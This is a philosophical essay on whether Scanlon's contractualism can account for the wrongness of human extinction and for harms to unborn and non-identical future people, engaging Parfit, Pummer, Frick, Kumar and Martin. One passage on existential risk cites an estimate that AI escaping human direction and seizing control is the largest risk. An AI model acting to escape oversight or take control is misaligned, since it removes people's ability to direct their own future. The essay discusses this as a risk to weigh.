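# Existential risk and unidentified future people in contractualist ethics

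## Scanlon's contractualism and the people a catastrophe affects

Contractualism is the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Its central idea is that an act is wrong if the agent cannot justify it to each person it affects. The word can also refer to any view that bases morality on contract or agreement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* sets that broader sense aside. Scanlon's idea applies most naturally to cases like a broken promise or a stolen bag, where somebody can object. Human extinction is a much harder case because most of the people it seems to deprive of something never come into existence, and nobody can yet identify the future people who will.

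The classic statement of what seems to be at stake comes from the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the second and third was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people would say the opposite. His reason was that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so if 1 per cent of people survive, nearly all of civilised history may still be to come.

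He expected two rather different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that never comes about. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but would regret losing the science, the art and the progress towards a just world that later centuries would have brought.

Scanlon's theory starts instead from complaints. A complaint is one individual's objection to a principle or an act, and its strength depends on what the principle or act does to that individual. With about eight billion people alive, the step from killing 99 per cent to killing 100 per cent means some 80 million further deaths. Each of those victims has an overwhelming objection to any principle that would permit the step, so a contractualist can easily call it wrong. But killing 80 million people in a war that left billions alive would be wrong for the same reason, and apparently just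 as wrong. This explanation takes no account of Parfit's billion years. The question is whether a theory based on complaints can take them into account, or needs to.

### How the test works

According to Scanlon's formula, an act is wrong if it breaks principles "for the general regulation of behaviour that no one could reasonably reject". The people who judge the principles know the facts, are under no pressure, and are looking for terms everyone could agree on. An act can be wrong even if nobody actually objects, so cruelty is still wrong when the victim keeps quiet. Almost every principle burdens somebody, so disliking a principle is not enough to reject it reasonably. The person's objection must be stronger than any objection others have to the alternatives.

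A contractualist might ask whether a trumpeter in a block of flats acts wrongly by practising at two in the morning. She would begin with a candidate principle that permits it, such as that people may play instruments at home whenever they please. She would then identify the standpoints from which to assess the principle. A standpoint is a position described in general terms, such as that of someone who wants to play, or of someone behind a thin wall who wants to sleep.

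She then asks what reasons go with each standpoint. Scanlon allows only generic reasons, the ones we can expect anyone in that standpoint to have, whatever their tastes. The woman next door may be deaf, work nights, or love the trumpet. None of this makes the principle acceptable, because it applies to everyone and people in general need sleep. Martin ties generic reasons to people's position rather than to anything peculiar about them.

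The sleeper's complaint against letting the trumpeter play at night is that she loses sleep, night after night. This is stronger than his complaint against a ban on playing at night, which is that he has to practise at six in the evening. She can therefore reasonably reject the permission, and if he is reasonable, he drops his objection to the ban once he sees what the alternative does to her. But he could reasonably reject a principle forbidding instruments at home at all hours, because it might force him to give up music altogether, which is a heavier burden than some daytime noise.

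According to the Stanford entry, if a principle imposes a burden b₁ on one person, and every alternative imposes a greater burden b₂ on someone else, then b₁ gives the first person no ground for rejecting the principle. This result doesn't depend on adding burdens together.

A principle can also burden people without reducing their well-being. Suppose a lawn survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it, and a principle lets only the members of a privileged racial minority walk on it. The people excluded are no worse off than they would be if nobody could walk on it, but they can still reject the principle because it treats race as a legitimate ground for giving out benefits and so fails to respect them.

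Critics object that the contractualist procedure is redundant. They argue that if pain is what makes torture bad, it also makes torture wrong, and the victim's power to reject a principle permitting torture adds nothing. Contractualists answer that lightning can injure a person as badly as a torturer can, but only the torturer treats her in a way he could never justify to her. They also don't accept "because it is wrong" as a reason for rejecting a principle, since the comparison of reasons is meant to determine what is wrong.

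Parfit raised a subtler difficulty in his 2016 talk *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*. If "wrong" is shorthand for "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", the formula is a tautology. Parfit thought Scanlon should make the bolder claim that failing the test makes an act blameworthy and unjustifiable to others, and gives the agent reason for remorse and everyone else reason for indignation. Scanlon had already conceded in 2004 that he should not have presented contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness. The distinction bears directly on extinction. A contractualist who treats "wrong" as shorthand can settle by definition what counts as an objection, but one who thinks failing the test explains why people deserve blame has to argue for excluding any consideration, including the loss of the human future.

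### Wrongs, harms and bad outcomes

These duties are directed. As Martin describes it, we owe certain conduct to a particular person and wrong her if we fall short. Being wronged differs from being harmed. The night-time ban leaves the trumpeter worse off, but enforcing it does not wrong him. In an example of James Woodward's, an airline turns a man away because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. In *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, Hurley and Weinberg treat this independence from outcomes as the important point. They hold that some of our reasons reflect each person's moral significance whatever the outcome, and that theories based only on bringing about the best state of affairs omit these reasons.

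An outcome can also be bad when nobody has acted wrongly. An asteroid too large and too sudden for anyone to deflect would end humanity without anyone having done wrong. Parfit reports that Scanlon believes outcomes can be good or bad impersonally, meaning apart from anyone's complaint, and that we can have strong reasons to prevent the bad ones. Scanlon's own example is animal suffering. He thinks indifference to it shows a moral fault, but this fault may lie outside his formula, which is meant to describe only what people owe to one another.

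Showing that a certain kind of extinction wrongs nobody does not show that it would be acceptable, or even that it would not be terrible. The debate often conflates whether extinction wrongs anyone with whether it would be bad. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the value of humanity and its extinction, observes that many philosophers assume extinction is bad or wrong and move straight to ways of avoiding it.

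### Other contracts, and utilitarianism

Other contract theories have more trouble with posterity than Scanlon's does. David Gauthier, working in the tradition of Hobbes, holds that morality consists of the forms of cooperation that self-interested people find mutually advantageous. Later generations can neither help nor harm us, though we can do a great deal to them, so on Gauthier's approach we have no obligations to people too distant in time to bargain with us.

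John Rawls asks which principles everyone would choose for the framework of a liberal society from behind a veil of ignorance, where no one knows who they are or what their place in society is. Ignorance makes the choosers impartial, since any of them might turn out to be anyone. But they are still self-interested, and to get them to save anything for their successors, Rawls had to add the assumption that they care about the next generation or two.

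In Scanlon's theory, people know who they are. They take others into account because they wish to justify themselves to them, and this wish does not require the others to be alive yet. The Stanford entry gives the example of a power plant that will leak radiation in the future. Its builder can sensibly ask whether the people who will suffer from the leak could reject a principle that permits him to build it, though he will never meet them and they can offer him nothing.

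Utilitarians include future people even more easily, because they add up well-being across persons. A billion more years of decent lives would add a very large amount to the total. Contractualists reject this kind of aggregation. They consider each person's reasons separately, allow reasons that have nothing to do with well-being, and claim to cover only one part of morality. A contractualist who wants to give weight to the next billion years has to find a person with an objection, or at least a standpoint from which one could be made.

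### Five groups of people

A catastrophe may affect the dead, people now alive, people who will exist whatever we do, people whose existence depends on what we do, and merely possible people. It helps to distinguish these groups because an argument that works for one often fails for another.

Living people have clear objections to a catastrophe, which may kill them, bereave them or leave them in terror. The dead are less obvious victims, but Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even if everyone alive agreed to end the human race, they would wrong their forebears, who sacrificed their lives and livelihoods for future generations.

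In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands. We can assume that the same people would have lived whether or not he checked. He could not have named any of them, but only because he lacked the knowledge. Anyone in the standpoint of a person living near the tank has a generic reason to reject a principle that lets technicians skip the check, even if nobody occupies that standpoint for two hundred years.

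Being unidentified differs from owing one's existence to a choice. Large policies alter who meets whom and when children are conceived, so after a century or so the population may consist of different people from those who would otherwise have lived. Parfit's case of Depletion, in which people now use up resources, depends on this effect. If the people who later exist have lives worth living, it is hard for them to say that the policy made things worse for them, since without it they would not have existed.

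Merely possible people could have existed but, given what others do, never do. Parfit's last step would leave an enormous number of them. They are not a fixed population, because who is merely possible depends on the act whose wrongness is in question. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, offers a notation that makes this easier to see. Comparing survival with extinction, she labels the people who exist in both outcomes p₁ to pₘ and those who exist in only one q₁ to qₙ. The q's are actual people if humanity survives, though their existence depended on the choice, and merely possible people if it dies out.

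Scanlon himself limits the scope of contractualism to actual people, past, present and future. He calls a restriction to those who now exist "obviously too narrow", and says contractualism gives no reason to think that people who will exist later have no moral claims on us.

### Two kinds of existential catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People can survive a catastrophe of the second kind. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. He puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six. The largest single risk, at one in ten, is artificial intelligence that escapes human direction and takes control from humanity, though Ord concedes that this is the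 most speculative of the major risks he discusses.

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose effective control over their collective future for good. Parfit's two camps would probably deplore it for much the same reasons as extinction, since it too could prevent most future happiness or achievement. For a contractualist, however, the two catastrophes are very different.

We can see why by adding a third group to Roberts's two. Let the q's again be those who live only if humanity survives and keeps control, and let r₁ to rₖ be those who live only if humanity survives but loses control. If humanity goes extinct, neither the q's nor the r's will exist. After the last deaths, there is nobody for whom things have gone badly, and nobody on whose behalf anyone could complain about the missing centuries. If humanity is permanently disempowered, the q's won't exist either, but there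 may be billions of r's. They are as real as anyone and may have much to resent, including having no say in what happens to them. But because they exist only as a result of the loss of control, they cannot easily claim that they would have been better off had their ancestors prevented it, if their lives are worth living.

So extinction leaves the contractualist short of people to complain, and disempowerment leaves her with a crowd of people whose complaints are hard to state. (The p's have ordinary complaints in both cases. Anyone alive at the time of a takeover, or due to be born soon afterwards whatever happens, can object to death or subjection in the usual way.)

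### Which objections count

Scanlon limits the admissible objections to a principle by two rules. Under the impersonalist restriction, the grounds for rejecting a principle must be tied to the well-being, claims or status of individuals. The individualist restriction admits only the complaints of single individuals, not a sum of complaints or the claim of a group. Parfit, who gave both restrictions their names, wanted Scanlon to drop them.

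As they stand, the rules exclude the objections of both groups that Parfit expected to agree with him about the last step. Utilitarians object to the loss of a sum of happiness, but no individual lacks that happiness. The science and art of later centuries have great value, but nobody's status or welfare suffers when people who never live fail to produce them. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) accepts this consequence. It considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, existing people would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. It concludes that only the last two are admissible from a contractualist perspective.

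Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly accept the reasons contractualists offer against extinction but object to the exclusion of the unborn. They hold that nothing inherent in this kind of contractualism prevents contractualists from giving weight to merely possible people, and they conclude that a contractualist who gives them none still needs an argument for doing so.

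## Whether people who are never born can object

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who wrote *What's wrong with human extinction?*, does give an argument for leaving merely possible people out. Beard and Kaczmarek quote it before they attack it. Suppose somebody proposes a principle that lets us not create a certain person, X. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. We wrong a person only if we fail to take her interests into account.
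2. Taking her interests into account means considering the burdens that a principle would place on her.
3. If we follow this principle, X never exists and so bears no burdens.
4. So we do not wrong X by following it.

Finneron-Burns adds a second reason, which she takes from the philosopher Rivka Weinberg. Existence is a precondition for having interests rather than an interest itself, so never existing cannot set anyone's interests back.

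Both grounds lead to Scanlon's own limit, which includes only actual people. Finneron-Burns had already defended this limit in *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem* (2016), arguing that we owe justification to future people but not to merely possible ones.

### Narveson's argument about duties

Much of this goes back to Narveson (1967). *Utilitarianism and New Generations* defends utilitarianism against the charge that it obliges us to have as many happy children as we can. Narveson, who was not a contractualist in that paper, replied that a utilitarian duty always arises on somebody's account, so we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake.

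Suppose nine people each have a happiness of 1, and a couple among them has a child with a happiness of 2. The average rises from 1 to 1.1, but none of the nine is happier, and the child is not happier than before, because she did not exist. Narveson compares this to a king who promises his subjects an increase in the general happiness and then annexes a city of very happy Martians.

He also had a more formal point. Take the duty to make everyone as happy as possible:

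∀y (if y exists, I make y as happy as I can)

The only way to break this duty is for there to be some y whom I have not made as happy as I could. A childless couple has not failed any child of theirs. Now take the duty not to inflict misery:

∀y (I do not inflict misery on y)

Suppose a couple has a child knowing that he will suffer all his life from a painful hereditary disease. They break a duty to him, because he now exists and they have inflicted misery on him. So a duty to the child can forbid having him but can never require it. Narveson thought promises work the same way. We have to keep our promises, but nobody thinks we should make as many as possible just to have more to keep.

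A contractualist can use Narveson's logic without accepting his utilitarianism. Her rule is also universal, since it requires treating every person according to principles that person could not reasonably reject. But the logic proves less than it seems to, because whether someone has broken a universal rule depends on whom "every person" includes. If it includes possible people as well as actual ones, the childless couple may have broken the rule. The argument therefore depends on Narveson's claim that non-existent people are not a special kind of people, which seems right.

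### Benefits that nobody receives

Beard and Kaczmarek consider three replies to Finneron-Burns's first ground, and reject one of them themselves.

One reply to step 2, which they take from Rahul Kumar, is that we can fail to take someone's interests into account without burdening them. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still treated the pedestrians on his route badly. If an act can wrong someone without burdening them, perhaps it can also be wrong without an existing victim. Finneron-Burns answers that there must at least be a standpoint whose interests the agent neglected, and that an actual person must be able to occupy it. This seems a good answer, because somebody could have been walking on the driver's route even if it was empty that night, whereas nobody could ever occupy the standpoint of a person who has been denied existence.

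The next reply denies step 3. Some philosophers hold that never existing is equal in value to a neutral life, one that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. On this view, X loses as much by not existing as she would if someone reduced her happy life to a neutral one. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this view because it would paralyse us. Nearly every principle has some effect on who comes to exist, so for nearly every principle, somebody would have an overwhelming objection. Finneron-Burns likewise objects that even everyday activities would be wrong.

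Their own reply starts from a paper by Parfit published after his death in 2017. Parfit argued that coming into existence with a good life can be good *for* a person without being *better* for her than never existing. He therefore proposed a "wide" principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less, whoever those people are. In 2011 he had written that we cannot appeal to the personal reasons of people who never exist, and should appeal instead to the impartial reasons of people who do. But by 2017 he thought that we have reasons of benevolence to do what is good for possible people, and that these differ only in degree from our reasons not to harm anyone. He promised to return to the claim that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, but he never did.

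Beard and Kaczmarek use this against step 2. They say that avoiding burdens is at most half of what people have an interest in, and that the other half is receiving benefits. In choices that don't affect who exists, a contractualist hardly needs to distinguish the two, since withholding a benefit from someone leaves her worse off than she could have been. The distinction matters only when the choice determines who exists, and they question why burdens alone should count in that case. The interests belong to the person in the outcome where she exists and is glad of it, so the argument doesn't need to attribute interests to someone who doesn't exist.

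Beard and Kaczmarek are right that the argument cannot depend on the word "burden". A stranger whom I could cure without any sacrifice has a complaint if I don't, and it makes little difference whether we say I burdened her or failed to benefit her. Those who deny that the unborn can object would do better to rest their case entirely on X's absence. If X exists, she is glad and has nothing to complain about, and if she doesn't, there is no one to have the complaint. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, says that there can be no such "ghostly" complaints, though he agrees that a happy person could be grateful to whoever created her. So one can grant Parfit that existence is good for people and still deny that the unborn can object to missing it. Beard and Kaczmarek also move rather quickly from saying that X's non-existence is not good for her to saying that it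 is bad for her, and then that it is a kind of harm. Parfit's distinction supports only the first of these claims.

Beard and Kaczmarek do better against the second ground. They point out that nobody who worries about the unborn thinks existence as such is in a person's interests; what matters is the kind of life. Somebody whose life is worse than nothing has a complaint about being created, even though he had to exist to have any interests. So a benefit or burden can't be disqualified just because it comes with existence. A defender can accept this, because the miserable person exists and so has interests, which are going badly. But then, as Beard and Kaczmarek say, the second ground adds nothing to the first.

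Finneron-Burns also objects in a footnote that if possible people could object to not being created, any act that prevented someone's existence would be wrong unless the burden of creating that person was greater than the good of existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the two kinds of claim needn't be equally strong. Claims to be better off could take priority over what they call existential claims, even when the existential benefit is huge.

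This avoids the absurd result but creates a problem they don't discuss. An existential claim must be weaker than a couple's ordinary wish not to have another child, or the couple would act wrongly by not having one. But the individualist restriction prevents us from adding claims together, so the claims of a trillion unborn people are no stronger than the claim of one. If everyone alive preferred not to have children, each couple's preference would outweigh the claims of the unborn, and humanity would end without anyone wronging them. Weak existential claims could still decide the matter when ensuring humanity's survival burdens nobody much, but they can't give the loss of later centuries the great weight that Parfit gave it.

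Beard and Kaczmarek concede that none of their arguments would force a contractualist to change her mind. They think she can legitimately deny the unborn any claims, and say only that she might also take other positions.

### Complaints that depend on the choice

Pummer's cases help answer the worry that it is arbitrary for a complaint to appear if we choose one thing and vanish if we choose another. Suppose one button would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and another would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anybody else. Whatever you do, creating Zeke is open to a complaint and failing to create Eve is not. Your choice determines whether there is anybody to voice the complaint, but not whether either option is open to one.

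A theory would be in serious trouble if its verdict on a choice changed depending on what you chose. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give an example while criticising the idea that we should defer to the attitudes to risk of everyone we affect. Suppose you can have a child in your twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, who will grow up cautious. Or you can have a different child in your thirties, certain of a merely satisfied life, who will grow up to love risk. If you have the first child, her caution implies that you should have waited, but if you wait, the second child's taste for risk implies that you should not have. Deferring to the attitudes of the child you have therefore can't guide your choice.

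Contractualists can avoid this problem if they judge each option by the complaints of the people who would exist under it. But a three-option case, which Pummer traces to Parfit, is harder. The numbers are levels of well-being, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | – |
| B | – | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | – | 100 |

If we choose A, Bobby can complain that he would have had 100 under B. Under B, Carley can say the same about C, and under C Amy can say it about A. If we compare the options two at a time, the comparisons form a cycle, and each option seems wrong. Scanlon's test avoids this by comparing the strength of the objections. Here each option gives someone an objection of 50, so nobody can reject any of them. This is close to one of the three solutions Pummer mentions, though he doesn't commit to any.

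### The procreation asymmetry

Most people share the intuition about Eve and Zeke. Philosophers call it the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but none to create someone just because she would be happy. Narveson first discussed it, and Jeff McMahan later named it. A theory based on complaints seems to explain the asymmetry with almost no extra assumptions.

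A critic can reply that this only moves the asymmetry. Zeke could complain if you created him, but Eve could be grateful, so the view must still explain why complaints make an act wrong when a lack of gratitude doesn't. Pummer admits that the view includes this second asymmetry, and says only that many people find it a compelling way to think about wrongness. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, instead tries to explain how existing with a miserable life could be worse than never existing, even though existing with a happy life is no better. He begins from a similar asymmetry about early death and appeals to conditional goods.

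Johann Frick, himself a contractualist, offers a deeper explanation in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing, and he rejects the view that well-being is something to promote. On his view, as with Narveson's promises, we have a reason to see to it that *if* we create someone, her life goes well. We can comply by creating a happy person or nobody, and we fail to comply only if we create someone miserable. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, call this a "wide-scope" principle because the reason covers the whole conditional and not just its second half. They criticise the account but think it more plausible than its predecessors. Aaron (2022) is more critical, arguing that the analogies fail and that even if we help people for their own sake,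 it doesn't follow that we have no reason to create happy ones.

In an earlier paper, Frick defended the related claim that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. He pointed out that governments assessing road safety ignore the happiness of the survivors' descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that governments ignore the descendants' misery as well, which Frick's claim would not permit. They suspect that officials leave these lives out because nobody knows how they will go. When we do know something, as with genetic research meant to spare future people a disability, we count the effects. They also doubt that Frick's claim supports the asymmetry as neatly as he thinks. Many people accept the asymmetry partly because they believe that prospective parents should be free to decide whether to have children, which has nothing to do with how much value a new life has.

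### From complaints to extinction

The asymmetry has the alarming consequence that, if we leave the living aside, every complaint is against continuing to have children. Suppose that if people go on having children, ten billion more will be born over the next century, and that all but one in a million of them will be glad to be alive. The other ten thousand will live in misery, and each of them can object to a principle that permits people to go on having children. If everybody instead stops and humanity dies out, none of the ten billion can object, because none of them will exist. The result would be the same if there were only one miserable person, or if the happy people numbered a trillion.

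Frick's conditional reasons don't prevent this, because continuing violates ten thousand of them and extinction violates none. (Frick doesn't want humanity to end, but his grounds concern the value of humanity as a whole.) Beard and Kaczmarek point out a similar problem for his claim about value. If good lives add nothing and bad ones subtract, then adding a new population much like our own makes the world worse, even if we think our own is doing well.

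The problem gets worse if someone can object to only part of their life. In Pummer's example, Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. She would be glad to exist on the whole, but she could still object to the six months. If that objection were enough to make creating her wrong, hardly anyone could permissibly have a child.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has reached a pro-extinction conclusion by a different route, combining a broadly utilitarian view of value with aversion to risk. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example, utopia has a value of 100, dystopia −100 and extinction 0, and a surviving civilisation has a 70 per cent chance of utopia and a 30 per cent chance of dystopia. The expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, so survival is better than extinction. A risk-averse person gives less weight to the better outcome, and might do so by squaring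 its probability. Survival then has a value of −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, so she prefers extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that anyone worried about a miserable future could try to prevent it directly, by working against permanent totalitarianism, war or poverty. They also doubt that humanity could die out peacefully, since even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that this would require complete compliance and no accidents. More realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as war or runaway climate change, would probably cause much suffering and might leave survivors to endure it.

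Contractualists can use some of this. If people can prevent misery with little sacrifice, those who would suffer it have a powerful objection to any principle under which nobody tries, and the living could object to a violent extinction on many grounds. But part of the reply depends on the value of happy lives. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say that, for the same reduction in the risk of misery, it is better to make a happy future more likely than to make extinction more likely. A theory based on complaints can't justify that preference by appealing to people who will never live, and some misery would surely remain.

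### What could outweigh the complaint of the miserable

Pummer thinks that the 60 good years in Amy's life make it permissible to create her despite the six bad months in it. A contractualist could say, more simply, that Amy has no complaint on balance. Neither argument applies to someone whose life would be bad overall.

The living have complaints of their own against a principle that forbids having children. Hereth calls the appeal to reproductive autonomy perhaps the most significant objection to anti-natalism, the view that procreation is generally wrong. The objection is that each person has a strong right to decide whether to have children, which implies a general permission to have them. Other complaints concern what life would be like for the last generation. But if a couple know that their child would suffer 60 years of agony, it is hard to believe that their interest in having the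 child is stronger than the child's interest in avoiding that suffering. In Narveson's example of the hereditary disease, the parents' interest seems plainly weaker.

Parents usually don't know how their child's life will go. Weinberg gives a contractualist account of this situation in *The Risk of a Lifetime*. She regards having a child as imposing a risk on that child. Roughly, prospective parents may impose the risk if it would not be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children on those terms. They must also intend to love and raise the child. Anyone applying the test assumes that they will exist, so they never have to decide whether they would rather be born than not. They weigh the danger of a bad life against the freedom to become a parent, both of which matter to people who actually live.

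A test like this could justify ordinary parenthood, even though some children will be miserable, because it weighs each child's complaint before anybody knows how her life will go. A child who turns out to be miserable may answer that she has to live that life however unlikely it was, and that when billions of people have children, somebody is practically certain to be in her position. So a contractualist who relies on the test has to explain why a person's complaint about her misery should be weaker because she had only a small chance of ending up miserable.

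Pummer offers a different counterweight, the happiness of other people. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which can make it wrong not to do something, from permitting reasons, which can only make doing it permissible. We have a requiring reason not to create a person who would suffer, but only a permitting reason to create one who would be happy. Nobody has to create Eve, then, but her happiness can help to justify an act despite the reasons against it. He applies this to risk too. If Amy had a 99 per cent chance of 60 happy years and a 1 per cent chance of six months of nothing but suffering, her likely happiness would make it permissible to create her.

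Pummer then imagines a button that would create billions of very happy people on a distant planet, along with one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing. He thinks it is permissible to press it. He suspects it would be permissible even if the one person were Zeke, with his 60 years of suffering, though he admits this is more controversial. But he thinks it would be wrong to create Zeke for the sake of people who would be only marginally happy, however many there were.

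This would permit humanity to continue without requiring it to. But a follower of Scanlon cannot simply add it to her theory. Her theory has no place for the gratitude of happy people, because if we never create them, they have no objection to a principle that forbids creating them. And the button that creates Zeke seems acceptable, if it does, partly because billions of happy people count in its favor. Pummer says that their points of view "at least partially aggregate", which the individualist restriction rules out.

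## The non-identity problem: people who exist only because of the harmful choice

Many of the people harmed by a choice with distant effects will exist only because of that choice. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it arises for almost any decision whose effects lie a century or more away. It complicates the complaints of people who will be born, which would otherwise seem much easier to establish because these people can be injured by radiation or die before carrying out their plans. People who will never be born may have no complaints at all.

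### Why large policies change who is born

A child grows from a particular egg and sperm. If her parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child instead of her. An energy policy changes when couples conceive and who forms a couple. When a mine opens in one town or a power station closes in another, people move for work and marry people they would not otherwise have met. Their children go on to have children of their own, and the differences spread. Martin (2024), in *Moralischer Kontraktualismus und das Nichtidentitätsproblem*, points out that even trivial decisions can change who is born, so a policy that a whole society follows will do so on a huge scale. After a few generations, we can assume that nobody alive under one policy would have been alive under the other.

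In Parfit's Depletion case, a community chooses between conserving certain resources and using them up. Compared with conserving them, using them up will make life slightly better for the next two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. Everyone's life will still be worth living.

His Risky Policy is closer to an existential catastrophe. A community buries nuclear waste where there is no danger of an earthquake for the next few centuries. This gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for a hundred years. Many centuries later, after the geology has changed, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. Parfit stipulates that the radiation affects only people born after the leak. It gives them an incurable disease that has no effects until it kills them at about age 40. Their lives, though short, are worth living.

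The case resembles that of the lazy technician who fails to check a tank, but there we assumed that the same people would have existed whatever he did. His victims would have lived longer if he had done his job. The victims of the Risky Policy can't say the same of the community, because they would never have existed under the safe policy.

The same goes for the victims of any catastrophe that comes long enough after the choice that caused it. If the waste leaked after five years, it would mostly kill people who were already alive when the community decided. After fifty years the victims would be a mixture, and after three hundred practically all of them would exist only because of the policy. Even if the leak killed everyone on Earth, the last generation could not say that they would have been better off under the safe policy. They would still have ordinary complaints about anything people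 did to them later. For example, an official who had a cure and withheld it would wrong them.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

For a contractualist, the difficulty is that four claims all seem plausible:

1. Choosing the risky policy wrongs the people it kills.
2. A choice wrongs a person only if she has a reason of her own to reject the principles that permit it.
3. She has such a reason only if some alternative would have left her better off or treated her better.
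4. No alternative would have left these people better off or treated them better, because under every alternative they would not have existed.

The last three claims together imply that the first is false. This holds even though contractualists care about more than well-being, because a person who never exists does not get fairer treatment or more respect either.

Some philosophers, including David Heyd and David Boonin, give up the first claim and accept that we owe future people nothing in cases like these. Most philosophers find that very hard to believe. Parfit thought the choice could be wrong because it makes the outcome worse, even though it wrongs nobody. But under the impersonalist restriction, nobody can reject a principle on that ground. Contractualists who want to say that the policy wrongs its victims have therefore mostly tried to reinterpret the second claim or deny the third.

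### From persons to positions

Scanlon said little about the problem in 1998, beyond calling it a substantive question within the morality of right and wrong. He went somewhat further in a 2021 reply to critics, where he wrote that the objections that matter are "reasons that any individual would have in virtue of being in a certain position". He had in mind someone who lives in very bad conditions because of a policy but would not have existed under a different one. He thought it was not obvious that people in this position have no objection, though he admitted that he had no worked-out view.

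Rahul Kumar developed the types-of-persons approach to the non-identity problem in three papers published in 2003, 2009 and 2018. It holds that we wrong a future person if we treat her according to a principle that someone of her type could reject.

Kumar's example of an employer and an employee shows why types might matter. We can work out what the two owe each other from the interests that people in those roles usually have, without knowing who they are. If a particular employer later cheats a particular employee, we can say that he has wronged her, because the general descriptions fit them. Kumar compares this to the way laws apply. "Employee" is a type, and the cheated woman is a token of it, meaning a particular individual who fits the description. In Kumar's view, what she is owed depends on the type, not on which individual she is.

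Kumar then adds an account of risk. Suppose a parent is teaching a small child to ride a bicycle when a reckless driver races past. Neither is hurt, but Kumar thinks the driver has wronged them both by exposing them to danger for no good reason.

Kumar also points out that we always measure a risk to someone under some description. A man's chance of going bald by fifty depends on whether we compare him with all men of his age or only with those of the same ethnicity. The right comparison depends on our purpose and on what we can know. Doctors might advise a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. If the couple ignores the advice, they put their child at risk, even if the child turns out healthy and never carried the dangerous mutation.

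According to the argument about the Risky Policy, the community can't know who will live near the waste in the far future, but it can expect that people will, so it should consider the standpoint of such a person. She has a strong generic reason not to want to die at 40, which we discount by how unlikely the leak is. The only reason on the other side is a somewhat higher standard of living for a century. If the risk is serious enough, her reason is stronger, and she can reject a principle that permits the policy. Once actual people are born who fit the description, the policy wrongs them. That they would not otherwise have existed doesn't affect the comparison.

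Parfit argued that someone in this position would waive any right the choice violated, since she is glad to be alive. Kumar replies that she may be unable to regret the choice when she looks back on it from inside her own life, but that whether it was permissible depends on how the community regarded the people who would come after it. Those people can blame the community for its indifference even if they cannot wish it had chosen differently.

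Finneron-Burns defends the approach in her 2016 article and her book *What We Owe to Future People* (2024). She argues that a person could reasonably reject a principle that left them with a life barely worth living, even though the principle caused them to exist. She also excludes merely possible people, which supports the approach because otherwise the people who would exist only under the risky policy could object to the safe one.

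### Martin's dilemma

Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, argues that defenders of this approach have conflated two views. A reason to object connects a person with a consideration. For example, if a new road would keep Ann awake, the prospect of losing sleep is a reason for Ann to object to it. On one view, the type "future person" itself has the reason to object, while on the other, an actual person has the reason and the consideration concerns her type.

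Suppose Dora will live in 2500 only if we choose Depletion, and Colin only if we choose Conservation. The numbers are levels of well-being.

| | Depletion | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 60 | – |
| Colin | – | 90 |
| "A person living in 2500" | 60 | 90 |

Only the bottom row shows a loss, and the bottom row is not anybody.

Martin objects that the type cannot have the reason, because a reason is always a reason for a person, which is how Scanlon himself defines it. Scanlon introduced standpoints mainly because we cannot find out what everybody wants. Elizabeth Ashford gives standpoints a larger moral role, using them to exclude eccentric preferences, but on her reading too they represent real individuals.

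The employer example works because employees mostly have the reasons we attribute to them. If we learned that this employer and this employee had different reasons, we should surely go by those instead. A court might have to apply the general description anyway, but a contractualist is supposed to ask what she can justify to the other person. In Dora's case, we know from the start that she lacks a reason the description attributes to her. Martin thinks that acting on the description would show respect for a type of person rather than for Dora.

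Now suppose that Dora has the reason, and that it concerns her type. Her objection is that Depletion makes people living in 2500 worse off, although it doesn't make *her* worse off. This seems to violate the individualist restriction on which objections count, because Parfit described a "general person" of this kind as a vast group of possible people, one of whom will be actual, and so not as an individual. Martin puts little weight on this point, because the restriction's main purpose is to stop people adding complaints together, and Scanlon has come to doubt the restriction.

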